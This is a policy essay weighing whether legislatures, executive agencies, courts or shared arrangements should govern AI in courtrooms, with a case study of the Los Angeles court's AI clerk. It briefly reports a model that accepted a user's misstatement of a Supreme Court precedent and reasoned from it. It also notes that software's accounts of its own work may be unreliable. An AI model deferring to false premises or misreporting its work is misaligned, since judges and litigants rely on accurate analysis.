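Texas Policy Research's *AI Governance Is Shifting From Legislatures to Courts and Bureaucrats* warns that guidance from courts and professional bodies hardens into binding norms before any elected official has voted on it. A 2024 opinion article, *AI should not be allowed to adjudicate cases in Canada's Federal Court*, makes a similar complaint about a court that left the subject to its own technology committee. Its reasoning points to Parliament as the proper place for the decision. The argument for legislatures has these steps:

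1. AI in courts affects the public's rights and money.
2. Elected bodies, which answer to voters, should decide matters that affect the public's rights and money.
3. Statutes are uniform and public, and court policies often are neither.
4. Therefore, legislatures should write the rules.

Almost everything a court does affects someone's rights. The rules of evidence do too, yet Congress mostly leaves them to judges. Supporters of legislative control can point out that Congress chose this arrangement and can change it, but that supports a legislature's right to decide who writes the rules more than a duty to write them all itself.

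A public vote in the legislature has value because opponents can testify beforehand and a later majority can repeal the law. However, voters seldom get a chance to judge a legislator on court software, and Texas Policy Research concedes that when legislators finally act, they often ratify norms that professional bodies have already written. Many state judges, including the trial judges in Los Angeles, face elections too, but these are a poor substitute for a legislative vote because the judge on the ballot may have had no part in writing the court's AI policy.

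The main problem with statutes is that technology changes faster than legislatures can update them. In *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (Sievers, 2026), Alexander Kolodin, a lawyer and Republican state representative in Arizona, acknowledges that his legislature's schedule leaves it badly placed to regulate something that changes so fast. Definitions also become outdated. California's SB 574 at first barred lawyers from entering confidential information into a "public" AI system. In August a committee deleted the word "public", according to ComplexDiscovery, and left a test based on who can access the information.

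The deletion also helps the case for legislatures. Before the bill became law, the committee replaced a label with a test that should last longer. Courts also have trouble defining AI. Law360 reports that the federal judges' own effort has slowed partly over the definition, and proposed Rule 707 is years from taking effect. Keeping rules up to date is a harder problem for legislatures. The Daily Journal noted that SB 574's sponsor, Thomas Umberg, reached his term limit this year, and his successors may not share his interest in the subject.

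A state statute can make rules uniform only within that state. Texas Policy Research favours a temporary federal pause on state AI laws, partly because dozens of different sets of rules would burden software companies.

### The argument for executive agencies

The UK's Ministry of Justice comes close to acting on this argument. According to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants*, the ministry plans to try out AI that analyses case material, does legal research and identifies cases ready for trial. The trial will take place in the Crown Court, which hears the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The ministry's control has limits, because judges there write their own guidance on using AI. The full argument goes further:

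1. Choosing a safe AI system takes technical staff, security expertise and purchasing power.
2. Executive agencies have these, and most courts do not.
3. The body best able to assess a system should decide how courts use it.
4. Therefore, executive agencies should choose and supervise the AI that courts use.

Choosing an AI system for judges takes legal knowledge as well as technical skill. When Ho and Martin asked a model a question that misstated a Supreme Court precedent, the model accepted the error and reasoned from it. A lawyer who knew the case would notice the error, but a security engineer probably would not. An agency could answer this objection by having lawyers test the software alongside its engineers.

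Courts have fewer resources for overseeing AI than executive agencies do. Texas expected its general AI law, which is not aimed at courts, to require 20 new employees, divided between the state's technology department and its attorney general. It also budgeted $4 million a year for outside experts, according to Texas Policy Research. Courts can partly make up the difference by pooling resources. NCSC's *AI sandbox* describes a shared test environment where court employees can try a tool based on ChatGPT while their data stays in a protected cloud controlled by the National Center for State Courts. But a test environment does not replace a security team. Ho and Martin want the judiciary to buy AI collectively, but they admit that even its combined order might be small compared with that of a mid-sized company with engineers.

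The weakest step in the argument for executive control is the claim that the best-equipped body should decide. The government is the most frequent party in court, so the executive would be setting standards for its own lawyers. Courts must sometimes judge the government's use of AI. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reports that a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-related errors by prosecutors in four cases.

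Trust between federal judges and the Justice Department has also declined. In an investigation that Techdirt republished in July 2026, ProPublica reviewed cases in which judges had criticised the department's lawyers since President Trump returned to office. In more than 40 of them, judges explicitly discussed the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their jobs properly and in good faith.

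Supporters of executive control can reply that an agency with no cases in court, such as NIST, would have less of a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to let such an agency test software and publish the results, but not to let it decide what judges may use, because its leaders answer to the same president or governor as the government's lawyers.

### The argument for shared control

California's SB 574, which tells the Judicial Council to review its AI standard in public, is a mild example of shared control. Kolodin took a related approach in Arizona. His bill would keep a person's conversation with an AI system out of evidence if the same conversation with a lawyer, doctor or member of the clergy would be privileged, and courts would work out the details in their rulings. A general argument for dividing the work in this way is:

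1. Courts do not reliably adopt and publish AI rules unless someone requires them to.
2. A legislature can impose that requirement without interfering in decisions.
3. Judges are better placed than legislators to decide what the rules should say.
4. Therefore, the legislature should require courts to adopt, publish and review AI rules, and the courts should write them.

California's judiciary brought in AI policies without the legislature, which counts against the claim that courts need legislation to do so. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that a majority of the state's trial courts now have policies on generative AI, because the Judicial Council required a policy before a court could use the technology. Supporters of legislative control can reply that few court systems have a council with that power, and that the federal Judicial Conference mostly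 makes recommendations.

A legislature that requires courts to have an AI policy might later dictate its contents, and the constitutional limits on statutes about judicial decisions are unclear in places. But for more than 20 years, federal courts have obeyed orders to publish their rules. A statute that listed the subjects a policy must cover and left the answers to judges would be much like those orders.

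The most likely failure is that courts will write rules that satisfy the statute but change nothing. The Los Angeles court's AI policy requires disclosure only when a document is written entirely with generative AI, the minimum under the Judicial Council's rule. A judge who changed one sentence of an AI draft would not have to disclose using AI. Legislators can make this kind of compliance harder by asking courts for policies and for facts such as which tools they use, the test results and the number of errors found. They could also borrow MacKenzie's sunset clause, so that a court had to stop using a tool until it published a review. A court could still write a superficial review, but its critics would have figures to challenge.

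### The AI clerk in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country, began testing an AI clerk in February 2026. The company Learned Hand built it from language models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) adds that the tool can condense hundreds of pages of filings and use samples of a judge's writing. The contract is worth about $314,000. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement with the same company, and its attorneys use the tool mostly for research memos. According to LawNext (2026), the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states also use the company's technology.

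Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, argues that courts cannot hire people fast enough to handle their growing workload. There is some evidence for that growth. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of civil lawsuits filed this year in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. A growing workload is a good reason to test an AI clerk, but it does not establish that Learned Hand's works. When CalMatters published its report in May, the company said it tested for accuracy and bias but had not released any results.

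Outsiders cannot tell how far the test has gone. The court says the test uses only motions that judges have already decided, but the contract allows testing on live cases. The court would not say whether plaintiffs know about the tool.

The four positions would lead to different arrangements:

| | Buying the tool | Telling litigants | Keeping the logs | Dealing with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
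| Courts | Court managers sign the contract | The court's policy decides | The court sets its own terms | Appeals and judicial discipline |
| Legislature | A statute sets minimum contract terms | A statute requires disclosure | A statute fixes what the court keeps and for how long | A statute gives the losing party a remedy |
| Executive | A state agency approves vendors | The agency writes the notice | The agency can inspect them | The agency suspends the tool |
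| Shared | The court buys and must publish the terms and test results | A statute requires notice, and the court writes it | A statute sets a minimum period, and the court holds them | The court must report errors, and a higher court investigates |

### Who should buy it

The court, rather than a state agency, should buy the AI clerk, because the software may help judges rule against the state. But the Los Angeles contract weakens the claim that court control puts people who know the work in charge. The contract includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs a judicial committee on technology, said that until recently she had not known the tool might be used beyond civil cases. She said ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations.

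The contract lets the court use the tool on criminal motions to exclude evidence and motions for relief after a conviction. It would also permit use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds of racial bias. Two judges told CalMatters that leaders of the criminal branch had raised the possibility of using it on these petitions at a lunch in March. Klapper and the court's executive officer, David Slayton, denied any such plan, and a spokesperson later confirmed that the contract allows this use.

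Vendors have an interest in wider use. Klapper proposed to Riverside's managers that they begin with one common civil motion and then "expand quickly once we earn our stripes". For criminal work, the Riverside court suggested the cases with the largest paper records, such as parole revocations and death penalty habeas petitions, in which prisoners argue that the state is holding them unlawfully. Software could save the most time in these cases, but they are also where a missed fact could do the most harm.

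Judges can decide which kinds of case a contract covers without negotiating its price. Before extending the tool to a division's cases, the court should publish its test results, take comments, and then get the approval of that division's judges. The comments would be useful. District Attorney Nathan Hochman called the use on criminal motions his greatest concern, and Deputy Public Defender Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes thought that using the tool on Racial Justice Act petitions would border on unethical. Neither prosecutors nor defenders should have a veto, but a court should hesitate when both object.

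The legislature should set minimum terms for every court's AI contracts. MacKenzie's list is a sensible start: disclosure of training data and known limitations, validation tests, access for auditors, and a ban on clauses that prevent review. A state agency could check each tool's security and report to the court.

### Who should tell litigants

The legislature should require the court to give notice of its AI use, because notice is the part the court has handled worst. A court testing an AI tool has an interest in avoiding complaints about the test, and this court would not answer a basic question from reporters. The notice could name the tool and the kind of motion it is used on without revealing any judge's thinking, and the court could write the wording itself.

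The timing of the notice matters more than its wording. California judges often release a tentative ruling before the hearing so that lawyers can argue against it. One Los Angeles judge, who spoke anonymously, feared that colleagues would get stuck on the tool's first analysis. If the notice came with the tentative ruling, lawyers could look for that problem while the judge could still change the ruling. A test that used only old motions would need no notice to the parties, and the legislature could exempt it if the court certified that limit.

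### Who should keep the logs

The court should hold the logs, and neither the vendor nor an executive agency should be able to read them. Ho and Martin want contracts to forbid AI companies from retaining judges' prompts, because a company with a case before a judge could adjust its strategy to what the judge had asked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all frequent litigants, and in Los Angeles the ban would have to bind them as well as Learned Hand. Giving a state agency access would create a similar problem in criminal cases, since the attorney general's office defends convictions on appeal.

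Without records of how a court used AI, nobody could investigate a mistake. Ho and Martin would have the judiciary's own system record which model and version produced each result, because a later update can change the answer. The court should also keep the prompts and drafts under seal until the time for appeal has run out. A statute could set that minimum period without letting legislators see the contents. Judges may object that law clerks' notes aren't kept this way, but a judge can ask a clerk what happened, while software's account of its own work may be unreliable.

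### What should happen when it errs

An appeal can correct a ruling, but it does not show whether the same fault affected other cases. The court reviews the AI clerk every quarter. Slayton did not say what the review involves, but a spokesperson later said the court holds the AI clerk to the same standards as law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis. But a fault in shared software can affect every judge who uses it, while a law clerk who misreads a statute affects one judge's cases.

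The court should therefore have to report serious errors to someone outside its management. The appeals court is the best choice. It belongs to the judicial branch, it did not buy the software, and in the Nevada County cases it has already decided that AI errors by prosecutors deserve investigation by a judge. It could decide the same about errors by a court's own tool. The legislature could require the reports and oblige the court to notify everyone whose case the fault may have affected. An executive agency should investigate only a security breach, and even then without reading the judges' drafts.

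The judge who signs a ruling remains responsible for it, as MacKenzie insists, but that should not excuse the vendor, Learned Hand. The contract should require the company to disclose known faults and help trace them, and should let the court suspend the tool at once. In May the court's spokesperson said that full use was several months, if not years, away, which leaves time to settle these terms before the court uses the tool in criminal cases.
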